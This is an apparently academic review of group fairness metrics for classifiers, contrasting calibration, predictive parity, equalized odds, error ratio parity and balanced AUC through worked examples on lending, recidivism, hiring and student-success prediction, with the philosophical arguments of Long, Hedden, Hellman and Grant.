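Guides often disagree on familiar cases, where they should usually agree if the priority determined the measure. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend fairness measures to decisions with more than two outcomes and illustrate the ordinary measures with examples. The table compares their examples with the guides' advice.

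| Case | Compare people with the same prediction | Compare people with the same true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Makhlouf and colleagues | Grazioso and colleagues |
| Hiring | Grazioso and colleagues | Makhlouf and colleagues; AI Verify Foundation |
| Lending | Makhlouf and colleagues, in one passage | Makhlouf and colleagues, in another; Ruf and Detyniecki; Barr and colleagues |
| Criminal justice | Barr and colleagues, for death sentences | Barr and colleagues, for reoffending; Grazioso and colleagues |

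Makhlouf and colleagues list disease prediction as a precision case, although they also call equalized odds well suited to it because a medical test can establish who is ill. Grazioso and colleagues use disease detection to illustrate equal opportunity. If a model finds 90% of sick people in one group and 60% in another, a sick person's chance of going undiagnosed is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. Which error is more harmful depends on what follows the prediction, so a user can't settle it just by knowing that the task is disease prediction. A missed diagnosis is worse if early treatment saves lives, and a false one is worse if the treatment is dangerous.

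Makhlouf and colleagues call child maltreatment a precision-sensitive case because of the cost of foster care, but elsewhere they write that wrongly flagging a safe child does less damage than missing a child at risk. According to their table, a precision-sensitive case in which false negatives matter more calls for equal NPV and rules out predictive parity. The punitive-or-assistive test does not help much either, because the same risk score could lead to a child's removal or to an offer of family support.

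**Hiring.** Two sources draw opposite recommendations from human review. The AI Verify Foundation recommends equal true positive rates when a person reviews the model's output, while Grazioso and colleagues use human review to argue for predictive parity. If 80% of the candidates invited to interview from one group are qualified but only 50% from another, recruiters will trust invitations differently depending on the group.

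The paper by Makhlouf and colleagues supports three different choices of measure for lending. They treat lending as a recall case, which leads to equal opportunity. Later they recommend predictive parity for it, because lenders do not observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. They also say that loan cut-offs move with the economy, and in their table they recommend the balance measures for recall cases with a moving cut-off. These measures compare average scores among people with the same true outcome.

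**Criminal justice.** Barr and colleagues say precision matters most for death sentences but recall matters most for predicting reoffending, because wrong classifications do serious social harm when parole boards use them. They give a similar reason for prioritizing recall in loans. But false positives and false negatives are both wrong classifications, so this reason cannot show that recall matters more than precision. Two other recommendations respond to the fear of punishing someone wrongly. Grazioso and colleagues focus on people who would not reoffend and recommend equal false positive rates, while Ruf and Detyniecki's rule would point to precision because being rated high risk is punitive.

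The guides also classify some measures differently. Barr and colleagues recommend the balance measures when precision and recall matter equally, and say these measures incorporate both. But the formulas they give average scores over people with the same true outcome, which does not involve precision. In their table, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend the balance measures for recall and warn against them for precision, which fits the formulas better.

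A more serious disagreement concerns biased data. Barr and colleagues prefer group measures when they suspect bias, because these compare predictions with recorded outcomes. They recommend balanced AUC in their reoffending example, even though they expect the data to be biased because police arrest some groups at higher rates. Makhlouf and colleagues warn against every measure that uses the outcome label if historical or measurement bias has made the label unreliable, and recommend comparing selection rates instead. Ruf and Detyniecki give similar advice where no reliable record of the true outcome exists. This second position is stronger, because a biased record of who reoffended distorts precision, recall, calibration and AUC.

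Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that node 22 is "difficult to answer categorically in several scenarios". They considered making one branch the default for unclear cases, but noted that this could often lead to a poor choice. They want users to treat the diagram as a guide that never overrides important details of the case. Barr and colleagues likewise warn that their flowchart may sometimes be too prescriptive.

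### Swapping the positive label

One difficulty is that precision and recall depend on which label counts as positive, and the guides do not fix that choice. Makhlouf and colleagues describe loan systems as predicting the risk of default but give the granting of a loan as an example of a positive outcome. Switching the positive label from default to repayment turns precision into negative predictive value (NPV) and recall into the true negative rate.

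Ruf and Detyniecki's test would give a lender opposite advice about the same decisions depending on which outcome is coded as positive. If repayment is the positive label, a positive prediction brings a loan, which is beneficial, so the test selects recall and a measure such as equalized odds. If default is the positive label, a positive prediction brings a refusal, which is punitive, so the test selects precision and a measure such as calibration. Yet swapping the labels leaves calibration, equalized odds and balanced AUC unchanged.

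The rule does lead to a measure of the same mistake under either labelling, which is refusing someone who would have repaid. In the example of 100 loan applicants with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender made this mistake 8 times. If repayment is the positive label, the measure is 8 out of the 50 people who would have repaid, or 16%. If default is the positive label, it is 8 out of the 40 people whom the lender refused, or 20%. Deciding which mistake causes the harm therefore determines whom to count but not which total to divide by, and the two families of measures differ in that total.

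This difference can change whether a classifier passes. Verma and Rubin's credit classifier meets the rule's requirement of equal recall when good credit is the positive label, but fails its requirement of equal precision when bad credit is the positive label.

A guide could avoid this problem by asking users to name the mistake in plain words. Makhlouf and colleagues come close to this by recommending equal recall if the positive outcome is desirable and equal false positive rates if it is undesirable. For loans, this advice requires creditworthy people in each group to face the same chance of refusal, whichever outcome the lender labels positive. But it works because both rates divide by the number of people with the same true outcome. Users would still need a separate reason to divide by that number rather than by the number of people who received the same prediction.

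Mixed labelling also occurs in practice. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts which students at a public college in Ontario will complete their programs on time, so that advisers can contact those at risk. They built a replica of the system from 168,550 student records, keeping about a quarter for testing. In their error rates, "positive" means predicted to succeed, and they tell readers who expect it to mean "flagged" to transpose the figures. For AUC alone, they reverse the scores so that the positive class is students at risk. The AUC is 0.863 either way.

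The labelling does matter for precision and recall. The published rates for their calibrated model, before any fairness adjustment, give these approximate figures:

| | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Did not succeed | 34% | 16% |
| Precision, success as positive | 80% | 90% |
| Recall, success as positive | 92% | 98% |
| Precision, at risk as positive | 79% | 81% |
| Recall, at risk as positive | 56% | 44% |

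Switching the positive label from success to risk shrinks the gap in precision between groups from about 10 percentage points to about 2, so predictive parity comes closer to holding. The gap in recall grows from about 6 points to 12 and changes direction.

McConvey and colleagues think the worst mistake is predicting success for a struggling student, who then never appears on an adviser's list. With risk as the positive label, this is a failure of recall. The system misses 44% of struggling domestic students and 56% of struggling international students, so international students fare worse. With success as the positive label, the same missed students count as a failure of precision. Of the domestic students predicted to succeed, 20% do not, compared with 10% of the international students, so domestic students fare worse.

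## The view that a prediction should mean the same in every group

The guides reserve calibration and predictive parity for decisions where precision matters most. Some philosophers think calibration matters in every decision, including those where the main worry is missing deserving people. They argue that if a score stands for different risks in different groups, anyone who acts on it will treat people with the same risk differently.

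### Equal risks and equal cut-offs

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, starts from how a decision-maker should set a cut-off. Let C_FP be how much worse a false positive is than a true negative, and C_FN how much worse a false negative is than a true positive. On a simple cost-benefit view, a positive decision is worthwhile when the person's chance of having the positive label exceeds

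C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If needlessly detaining a defendant is four times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, the cut-off is 4/5, or 80%.

In Long's example, a court detains every defendant who scores 8 or more. Unknown to the court, a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. Detention at that score is therefore needless for 20% of white defendants and 40% of black defendants. By the formula, a 60% cut-off suits someone who thinks needless detention is one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release. The court in effect gives needless detention less than half as much weight when the defendant is black as when the defendant is white.

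This argument applies whether precision or recall has priority. A lender that cares most about recall will choose a low cut-off, but if the scores understate women's chances of repaying, it will still refuse some women who are more likely to repay than some men it approves. Long does allow different cut-offs when errors harm one group more, as pretrial detention may harm black defendants more. That exception depends on the size of the harm, not on base rates.

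The argument supports predictive parity less well than calibration. Someone who sees only the label "high risk", not the score, has the same reason to want the label to be equally reliable for every group. But, as with groups A and B earlier, equalizing precision usually requires different cut-offs for different groups. People with equal risk are then treated differently, which conflicts with the argument for calibration.

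### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long also argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. Suppose an instructor grades papers from two discussion sections. Each paper truly deserves an A or a B, and a B is the positive prediction.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
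| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B (false positive rate) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long answers in three steps:

1. A higher false positive rate in Filbert's section gives him no reason to wish he had been in the other one, because the instructor would have graded his paper in the same way there.
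2. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that the procedure is unfair because of that difference.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Filbert can still complain that his grade is wrong. To reinforce the first step, Long supposes that the instructor grades Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. Section 1's false positive rate is then 15%, still well below Section 2's 40%, yet Filbert would be better off staying in Section 2.

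Long describes the original grading as calibrated, but the counts satisfy only predictive parity. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in Section 1 and 6 of 10 in Section 2, so an A means different things in the two sections.

The first step also requires more information than the counts provide. The counts are consistent with an instructor applying one standard, if the papers that got an A in Section 2 were mostly close calls. They are equally consistent with the instructor being harder on good papers in Section 2, which would give Filbert a reason to switch. Neither equal precision nor unequal false positive rates can show which explanation is correct.

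Suppose a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest and wants equal false positive rates across racial groups. Black defendants in the COMPAS data have a higher base rate of rearrest, so the government would have to set a higher cut-off for them. Some would then miss out on the money while white defendants with the same risk received it. Long thinks fairness gives no reason at all to do this.

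Long accepts that people with the same true outcome should face the same odds when the decision-maker knows that outcome. If 150 people are equally suited to a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of being left out. A court cannot run such a lottery because it does not know who would be rearrested. Defenders of equal error rates, such as Hellman and Grant, still think people should be compared by their true outcomes.

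### The thieves

The thieves example, which Barr and colleagues take from Grant, shows the difference between the two views more clearly. Flagging every professional and no amateurs gives equal precision but very different error rates, and the full counts show why.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, all flagged | 100 | 10 |
| of whom reoffend | 90 | 9 |
| Amateurs, none flagged | 10 | 100 |
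| of whom reoffend | 1 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 99% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 1% |

The system treats all professionals alike, regardless of group. The false positive rates differ because 10 of the 19 people in Group 1 who do not reoffend are professionals, compared with 1 of 91 in Group 2.

A system could satisfy equalized odds here and keep some accuracy, contrary to what Barr and colleagues say, but it would make many more errors. If the system's only information about risk is whether someone is a professional, the most accurate solution flags 66 of the 100 professionals in Group 1, chosen at random, and none of the amateurs. In Group 2 it flags all 10 professionals and 34 of the 100 amateurs. Recall is then about 65% and the false positive rate about 35% in both groups, while the share of correct predictions falls from 90% to 65%. Some amateurs in Group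 2 with a 10% chance of reoffending would be flagged, while some professionals in Group 1 with a 90% chance would not.

### Hedden's coins

The thieves' groups have different base rates. In a case from Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the base rates are equal and most fairness measures still fail. Everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

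1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. This algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact, ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.
3. It can violate all the statistical criteria that Hedden considers, except calibration.
4. So fairness requires none of the others.

For the third premise, Hedden puts 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins in Room A, and 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins in Room B. If the coins land in exactly the expected proportions, the results are:

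| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Hedden does not discuss AUC, but AUC calculated from the same numbers also differs between the groups. Predictive parity fails too, so the coin case counts against one of the two measures the guides recommend for precision and both of the measures they recommend for recall, equalized odds and balanced AUC.

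Surviving this test does not prove that fairness requires calibration, so Hedden also argues that a miscalibrated score has different evidential value in each group. Hedden adds that fairness may need only the weaker version of calibration. An algorithm may also have to use group membership to be calibrated. If the coins had no labels, and every coin in Room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in Room B a 30% chance, only an algorithm that used the room could be calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to allow that.

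### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes only that coin, but most predictions about a person use data about other people. An insurer, for example, could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record or from the records of drivers of similar age and sex. They argue that the second method needs special justification because it does not treat the driver as an individual. Equalized odds might be part of that justification, even if fairness does not require it for coins.

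Viganò and colleagues accept Hedden's conclusion that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in general, and claim only that one of them may be necessary when predictions use other people's data. Their distinction does not answer the second version of Hedden's case, which starts with any calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending, including one trained on other people's records, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The algorithm can fail the same criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. This leaves open whether race or gender differs from a room in a way that makes equal error rates necessary. Hedden acknowledges that, unlike rooms, such groups have histories of oppression and influence the features that algorithms use.

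Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reply that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair only if it leaves one group worse off. In their first case, a film service's scores are accurate for women but not for men. A film someone enjoys is worth +1, one they dislike −1, and not watching 0, so users should watch whenever their chance of enjoying the film exceeds 50%. The inaccurate scores lead men to make worse choices. Men could still be worse off if error rates were equal. If the service wrongly recommends films that men have a 10% chance of enjoying and films that women have a 40% chance of enjoying, each mistake leaves men worse off by 0.8 on average and women by 0.2.

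In their second case, a judge uses calibrated risk scores but sets different cut-offs for men and women to equalize error rates. This makes the "high risk" label more reliable for one sex than the other. Loi and Heitz see no discrimination, because the only harm they count is imprisoning people who would not reoffend, and among those people the judge imprisons the same share of men as of women.

The case is a stronger objection to predictive parity than to calibration, because the scores behind the labels remain calibrated. It also depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not reoffend, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose 60% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly imprisons a tenth of these people in each group. The judge then wrongly imprisons 6% of all the men and 8% of all the women. Anyone who thinks the average should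 cover everyone therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Benjamin Eva (2022) criticizes calibration itself with an example that Hu (2024) discusses in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. In it, an insurer scores drivers only by credit rating, giving a 5% risk to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit.

| | Score | Actual risk, young drivers | Actual risk, old drivers |
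|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average risk and average score. Eva concludes that the scores are fair to both age groups even though they are not calibrated. Hu answers that this does little for an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. The insurer has also sorted young drivers by something that does not predict their accidents. Hu's answer is convincing if fairness is owed to individual drivers, but Eva was asking about fairness to groups.

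The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* objects more broadly that people do not regard every lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that they should not judge algorithms by a different standard. This challenges calibration as a strict requirement but does not explain why acting on misleading scores would be harmless.

### The reference class problem

Hu's own objection is that calibration cannot make a score mean the same thing in every group, as its defenders promise, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome.

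| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome among people who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Choosing which of these figures applies to Emily is an example of the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory. Calibration by race gives the right figure only if race is the right group to use for her and for everyone else with a score. Checking calibration in more groups helps but cannot show which figure is right, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group made up of the people it got wrong.

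*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, though statistics alone still cannot determine one person's probability.

Hu's objection defeats the claim that calibration by race lets a judge read every defendant's score in the same way, but miscalibration can still do harm. In Long's example, the inflated scores still lead to more needless detentions of black defendants, whatever reference class is right for each of them. Hu also accepts that if scores are miscalibrated between groups, some people with the same score must have different risks, so failing a calibration test is more informative than passing one. The objection does not favor equal error rates either, since Hu argues that every group statistic faces the same problem when someone uses it to judge fairness to an individual.

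### Calibrated scores that ignore useful information

A lender can also produce calibrated scores by leaving out information that would help some applicants. Long writes that people could object if someone chose a calibrated procedure to disadvantage their group, and cites the literature on redlining, the practice of refusing people credit because of their neighborhood.

Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 loan applicants. In X, 80 live in the north of a city and 20 in the south, and in Y the numbers are reversed. In both groups, 60% of northern applicants and 80% of southern applicants would repay. The lender looks only at the address, gives northern applicants a score of 0.6 and southern applicants 0.8, and approves those who score at least 0.7.

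| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Would repay | 64 | 76 |
| Approved and would repay | 16 | 64 |
| Recall | 25% | 84% |

The scores are calibrated and precision is equal, yet the lender misses three-quarters of the people in X who would repay.

Now suppose that half of the northern applicants in each group have steady incomes and a 90% chance of repaying, while the other half have a 30% chance. A lender who checked incomes would approve another 40 people in X and 10 in Y. Recall would rise to 81% in X and 96% in Y. Precision would also rise, but to 87% in X and 81% in Y, so predictive parity would no longer hold. Both lenders would pass a test of calibration, but the lender who checks incomes would fail a strict test of predictive parity that the lender who looks only at addresses would pass, even though checking incomes serves both groups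 better.

The recall gap is a sign that something may be wrong with the first lender, but it is not proof. Recall also differs widely between the two groups of thieves, at 99% and 47%, even though that system uses all the information it has. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to find out what information the lender had or could easily have obtained, and whether using it would have improved the predictions.

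## The view that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of error

The lender who looked only at addresses had calibrated scores and equal precision, yet missed three-quarters of the people in group X who would have repaid. Defenders of equal error rates argue that people who qualify for a good outcome, as these people did, should have the same chance of getting it whatever their group.

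### Equal chances, and who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues contrast equalized odds and equal opportunity with demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates in every group. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and fail demographic parity. The same lender would satisfy the other two measures, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

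Their second argument concerns who is harmed by poor predictions. Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay, but the lender's score is less accurate for D. The lender approves 400 good applicants and 100 future defaulters in C, compared with 300 and 100 in D. It therefore refuses 20% of C's good applicants and 40% of D's. To equalize recall, it lowers the cut-off for D and approves 400 good applicants and 200 future defaulters. This shifts part of the harm from D's good applicants to the lender, which now has 100 extra defaults. The lender can reduce those defaults by collecting better data on D, so requiring equal recall gives it a reason to collect that data.

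But the lender can also equalize recall by refusing a random quarter of the people it had approved in C. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, this costs the lender half as much as lending more in D. It also denies loans to a hundred good applicants in C without helping anyone in D. The argument about incentives therefore works only if something stops the lender from treating the better-served group worse.

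Equal opportunity in this sense is also narrower than its name suggests. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine an employer choosing among 20 men, 16 of them qualified, and 20 women, 2 of them qualified. The employer hires 8 qualified men and 1 qualified woman, which satisfies equalized odds. But they warn that this could widen the gap between the groups over time, since well-paid parents can afford better schooling for their children. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires that everyone have enough opportunity to develop the qualifications.

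### Hellman on belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity is mainly about what to believe, while fairness is usually about how to treat people. A decision-maker who knows that a positive prediction is right 75% of the time in both groups knows how confident to be, but not what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby who probably has no infection, because untreated rabies is fatal.

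One objection is that judging one group by a less accurate test is unfair. Hellman considers an exam that gives good grades to too many unprepared men, so a well-prepared man can't distinguish himself from them. She replies that if nobody knows which test-takers are men, a well-prepared woman can't distinguish herself from them either. Both could ask for a better exam, but neither can complain of unfairness between the sexes. Hellman concedes that the direction of the inaccuracy matters, and that giving a group worse scores than it deserves may be more troubling than giving it better scores than it deserves.

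Long's court example is harder for Hellman to answer. The court treated the two groups differently, detaining white defendants at an 80% risk of rearrest and black defendants at 60%, because the same score corresponded to a different risk in each group. Hellman herself says that juries requiring less confidence to convict black defendants than white ones would be disparate treatment by race. Her argument shows that equally reliable predictions don't guarantee fair treatment, but predictions that are less reliable for one group can still cause unfair treatment.

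### Hellman's error ratio

Hellman's positive proposal is "error ratio parity", which means that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is the same in each group. Her argument has four steps:

1. The harm done by each kind of error determines when to act. Airport security searches people on slight suspicion because missing a terrorist can cost lives. Criminal courts demand much more, on the principle that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer.
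2. A policy can be stated either as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable ratio between the two errors.
3. Requiring different levels of confidence for black and white defendants is disparate treatment by race.
4. Accepting different error ratios for them is therefore disparate treatment too.

In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if the tool's designers worried more about missing reoffenders when defendants were black and more about wrongly flagging people when defendants were white.

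Error ratio parity is weaker than equalized odds. If the false positive and false negative rates are 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another, the ratios match, although people in the second group are twice as likely to suffer either error. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar measure, "treatment equality", which uses the numbers of errors instead of the rates. A classifier can satisfy equalized odds but fail treatment equality. When groups A and B had equal error rates, A had 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, while B had 160 and 40.

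The main objection is that the second step does not hold for whole groups. A 50% probability cut-off requires the same level of confidence for groups A and B. Yet A's false positive rate equals its false negative rate, while B's false positive rate is about a tenth of its false negative rate. Hellman accepts this objection. The ten-to-one principle applies to people with equally strong evidence against them, but a group's error rates also include people with much stronger or weaker evidence against them.

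She therefore concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. They give people a reason to look more closely at two possible problems:

- **Inaccurate data.** Arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. In a 1976 US Supreme Court case about drinking ages, Justice Brennan made this point about drunk-driving statistics, suggesting that police arrested reckless young men but saw young women safely home.
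- **Past injustice.** If black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a tool that treats low education as a risk factor uses one injustice to justify another.

An auditor who notices a difference in base rates could investigate both problems without calculating any error ratio. Hellman answers that the ratio shows how that difference affects people, which strengthens the case for spending money on better data.

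She does not recommend equalizing the ratios by adjusting cut-offs, and thinks US constitutional law forbids different cut-offs by race. She prefers to make errors less harmful, for example by offering services instead of detention, and to make predictions more accurate. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not black defendants, a model might use race so that housing affects only white defendants' scores. Her argument therefore supports monitoring error rates but not forcing them to be equal.

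Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, also rejects using statistical criteria as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. A result from Hardt and colleagues supports this caution. They prove that situations with different causes, and possibly different intuitive verdicts about fairness, can produce the same statistics for group, outcome and prediction, so no test based only on those statistics can tell them apart.

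Hellman also answers the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a criminal justice tool by its overall effect on a racial minority, including the members it protects from crime. She imagines an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Less skilled men who never took the exam gain because they face less competition for jobs, but this does not make the grading fair to the men who took it. The example shows that benefits to some members of a group do not cancel unfairness to others, but not that governments should ignore those benefits when deciding whether to use a tool. Hellman accepts that the benefits matter morally.

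### Grant's revised version

Grant goes further and argues that fairness requires equalized odds, but only after changing what counts as an error. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Whether a person qualifies for a given treatment is already settled when the decision is made. For a medical test, it depends on whether the person has the disease. For pretrial detention, it depends on whether the person's actual risk is high enough to justify detention, not on whether they later reoffend.
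2. In a fair procedure, equally qualified people have the same chance of being classified correctly, whatever their group.
3. A procedure that is more likely to misclassify qualified people from one group is therefore unfair, even if its users cannot tell.

This version avoids the objection about base rates. If a 90% risk justifies detention and a 10% risk does not, the system in the thieves example makes no errors in Grant's sense, even though its false positive rates are very different. The same reply works for the coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, where the algorithm classifies every coin correctly by its true chance, regardless of how the coins land.

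Grant also worries that disadvantage can produce misleading evidence. Having few legal ways to earn money may be a risk factor for reoffending, but many people in that position pose little risk. A court that relies on this factor will tend to misjudge low-risk people as high-risk more often when they come from poor communities than when they come from wealthier ones. This is a strong objection to relying on calibration alone, because scores can be right on average while low-risk people in one group are much more likely to get a high score than those in another.

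An auditor has no direct way to test for the revised version, because nobody can observe a person's true risk. Court records show who was rearrested, but not whose risk was high enough to justify detention. Grant accepts that people can't always know whether a procedure is fair. Guides tell users to compare ordinary error rates, which Grant's argument does not support for predictions of reoffending. The two versions are the same when the outcome is already a fact, such as whether a defendant committed the crime.

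Grant supports the second step with judgments about particular cases and leaves open why fairness requires equal chances. The revised version can also conflict with calibration if race is evidence of risk that no other available information captures.

*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) distinguishes the recorded outcome from the "moral ground truth", the fact that justifies treating people differently. Standard equalized odds compares error rates based on the recorded outcome, so satisfying it may not be fair if the two differ.

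Under the principle in *Fair Equality of Chances*, people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit, regardless of group. If the true outcome is the justification and the decision is the benefit, the principle gives equalized odds. Lending fits this pattern if willingness and ability to repay are what entitle someone to a loan. If the decision is the justification and the outcome is the benefit, the principle requires predictions to be equally reliable across groups. Insurance could fit that pattern, since customers who pay the same premium might expect the same average payout. On this view, the choice of fairness measure depends on what justifies unequal treatment, not on whether precision or recall matters more.

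### The half of equalized odds that is not about recall

The guides recommend equalized odds when recall has priority, but it requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal recall. Equal opportunity requires only equal recall, and the full counts from Makhlouf and colleagues' extreme hiring example show what can happen without the false positive requirement.

| | Women | Men |
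|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 2 | 2 |
| Qualified and recommended | 1 | 1 |
| Unqualified | 1 | 95 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 0 | 94 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 99% |
| Precision | 100% | 1% |

Makhlouf and colleagues say the extra unqualified men are a problem for the employer but not a very serious one for fairness between the sexes, provided qualified men and women are equally likely to be missed. This is plausible if everyone the system recommends gets a job. But if there are only a few jobs, the 94 unqualified men compete with the one woman it recommended, and equal recall at the screening stage does not give her an equal chance of being hired.

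In punitive decisions, the false positive half of equalized odds can matter most. When "positive" means guilty or likely to reoffend, equal recall means that the system catches the same share of guilty people or reoffenders in each group. Only equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. Makhlouf and colleagues call this requirement "predictive equality" when it is used alone, and recommend it for face recognition in criminal investigations, where a system might wrongly identify innocent dark-skinned people more often than others.

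They also give two different answers for firing. Their advice for undesirable outcomes leads to predictive equality, but they classify firing as a precision case, which leads to predictive parity.

### Two ways to protect the innocent

Someone who wants to protect innocent people could care about the share of punished people who are innocent, or about the share of innocent people who are punished. Hellman's made-up parole figures show how much the two shares can differ. Here, "innocent" means the person would not reoffend, and "punished" means the tool rates them high risk and they stay in prison.

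| | Black prisoners | White prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 66 | 38 |
| Innocent | 34 | 62 |
| Punished | 80 | 21 |
| Innocent and punished | 20 | 5 |
| Share of the punished who are innocent | 25% | 24% |
| Share of the innocent who are punished | 59% | 8% |

An innocent black prisoner is about seven times as likely to stay in prison as an innocent white prisoner. But predictive parity nearly holds, so someone following a guide that treats this as a precision case would find little wrong.

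The opposite can happen too. If a positive prediction led to punishment and the predictions satisfied equalized odds, innocent people in groups A and B would face the same average risk of being punished. But a fifth of the people punished in A would be innocent, compared with half in B.

The two figures are useful to different people. An official reviewing the cases of people already in prison needs to know how many of them are innocent. An innocent person who has not yet been tried cares more about the chance of being wrongly convicted. Di Bello and O'Neil take the innocent defendant's point of view in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, arguing that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges.

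This right requires more than equal false positive rates for racial groups. Suppose prosecutors in a sexual battery case lack physical evidence and want to tell the jury that the defendant grew up in a violent home, because people with that background commit the crime more often. Even if the statistic is accurate, using it exposes innocent people from violent homes to a greater risk of false conviction than other innocent people. This disparity could exist even if the average false positive rates for black and white defendants were equal. Hellman, by contrast, objects only to disparities between protected groups.

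Long's grading example is a problem for any argument that infers individual risks from group averages. Filbert's section had four times the false positive rate of the other section, but he would have received the same grade in either. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes a more precise requirement, that people should not face unequal risks of error because of their protected characteristics. Under this rule, Filbert would have a complaint only if being in his section had made the error more likely. The paper adds that a system may need to use protected characteristics explicitly to equalize these risks, so removing race or sex from the data does not guarantee that the system meets the requirement.

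## The view that scores should rank people equally well in every group

Moving a cut-off can equalize recall without improving the score. When the lender approved more applicants from group D to match group C, the score became no better at distinguishing D's good applicants from its future defaulters. Balanced AUC compares the scores themselves. It requires a random actual positive to have the same chance of outranking a random actual negative in every group.

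### The case for balanced AUC

AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so comparing it across groups suits a lender that changes its cut-off as interest rates change, or a credit score that many lenders use in different ways. If a score ranks one group's members less well, changing the cut-off will not equalize AUC, so the score's developers need better data on that group or a better model.

Kallus and Zhou (2019) point out in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that a difference in base rates alone does not change AUC. The scores for the first 100 loan applicants have an AUC of 0.82. If there were ten times as many defaulters at every score, the share of applicants who repay (the base rate) would fall from 50% to 9%, and precision at a cut-off of 0.5 from 70% to 19%. The AUC would still be 0.82, because a random defaulter would have the same chance of any given score as before.

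In practice, though, base rates often differ because the groups contain different mixes of people, and the mix does affect AUC. In the thieves example, the AUC is 0.73 in both groups. A third group with 55 professionals and 55 amateurs would have an AUC of 0.90, even though the system has the same information about each person. Ranking is easier when a group divides evenly into high and low risks. An unequal AUC may therefore mean that the system has worse information about one group, or only that the group contains more people with similar risks.

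### What AUC has to do with recall

Barr and colleagues link balanced AUC to recall because AUC incorporates the true positive rate. AUC is the average recall across all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so two groups can have the same AUC but very different recall at the cut-off in use.

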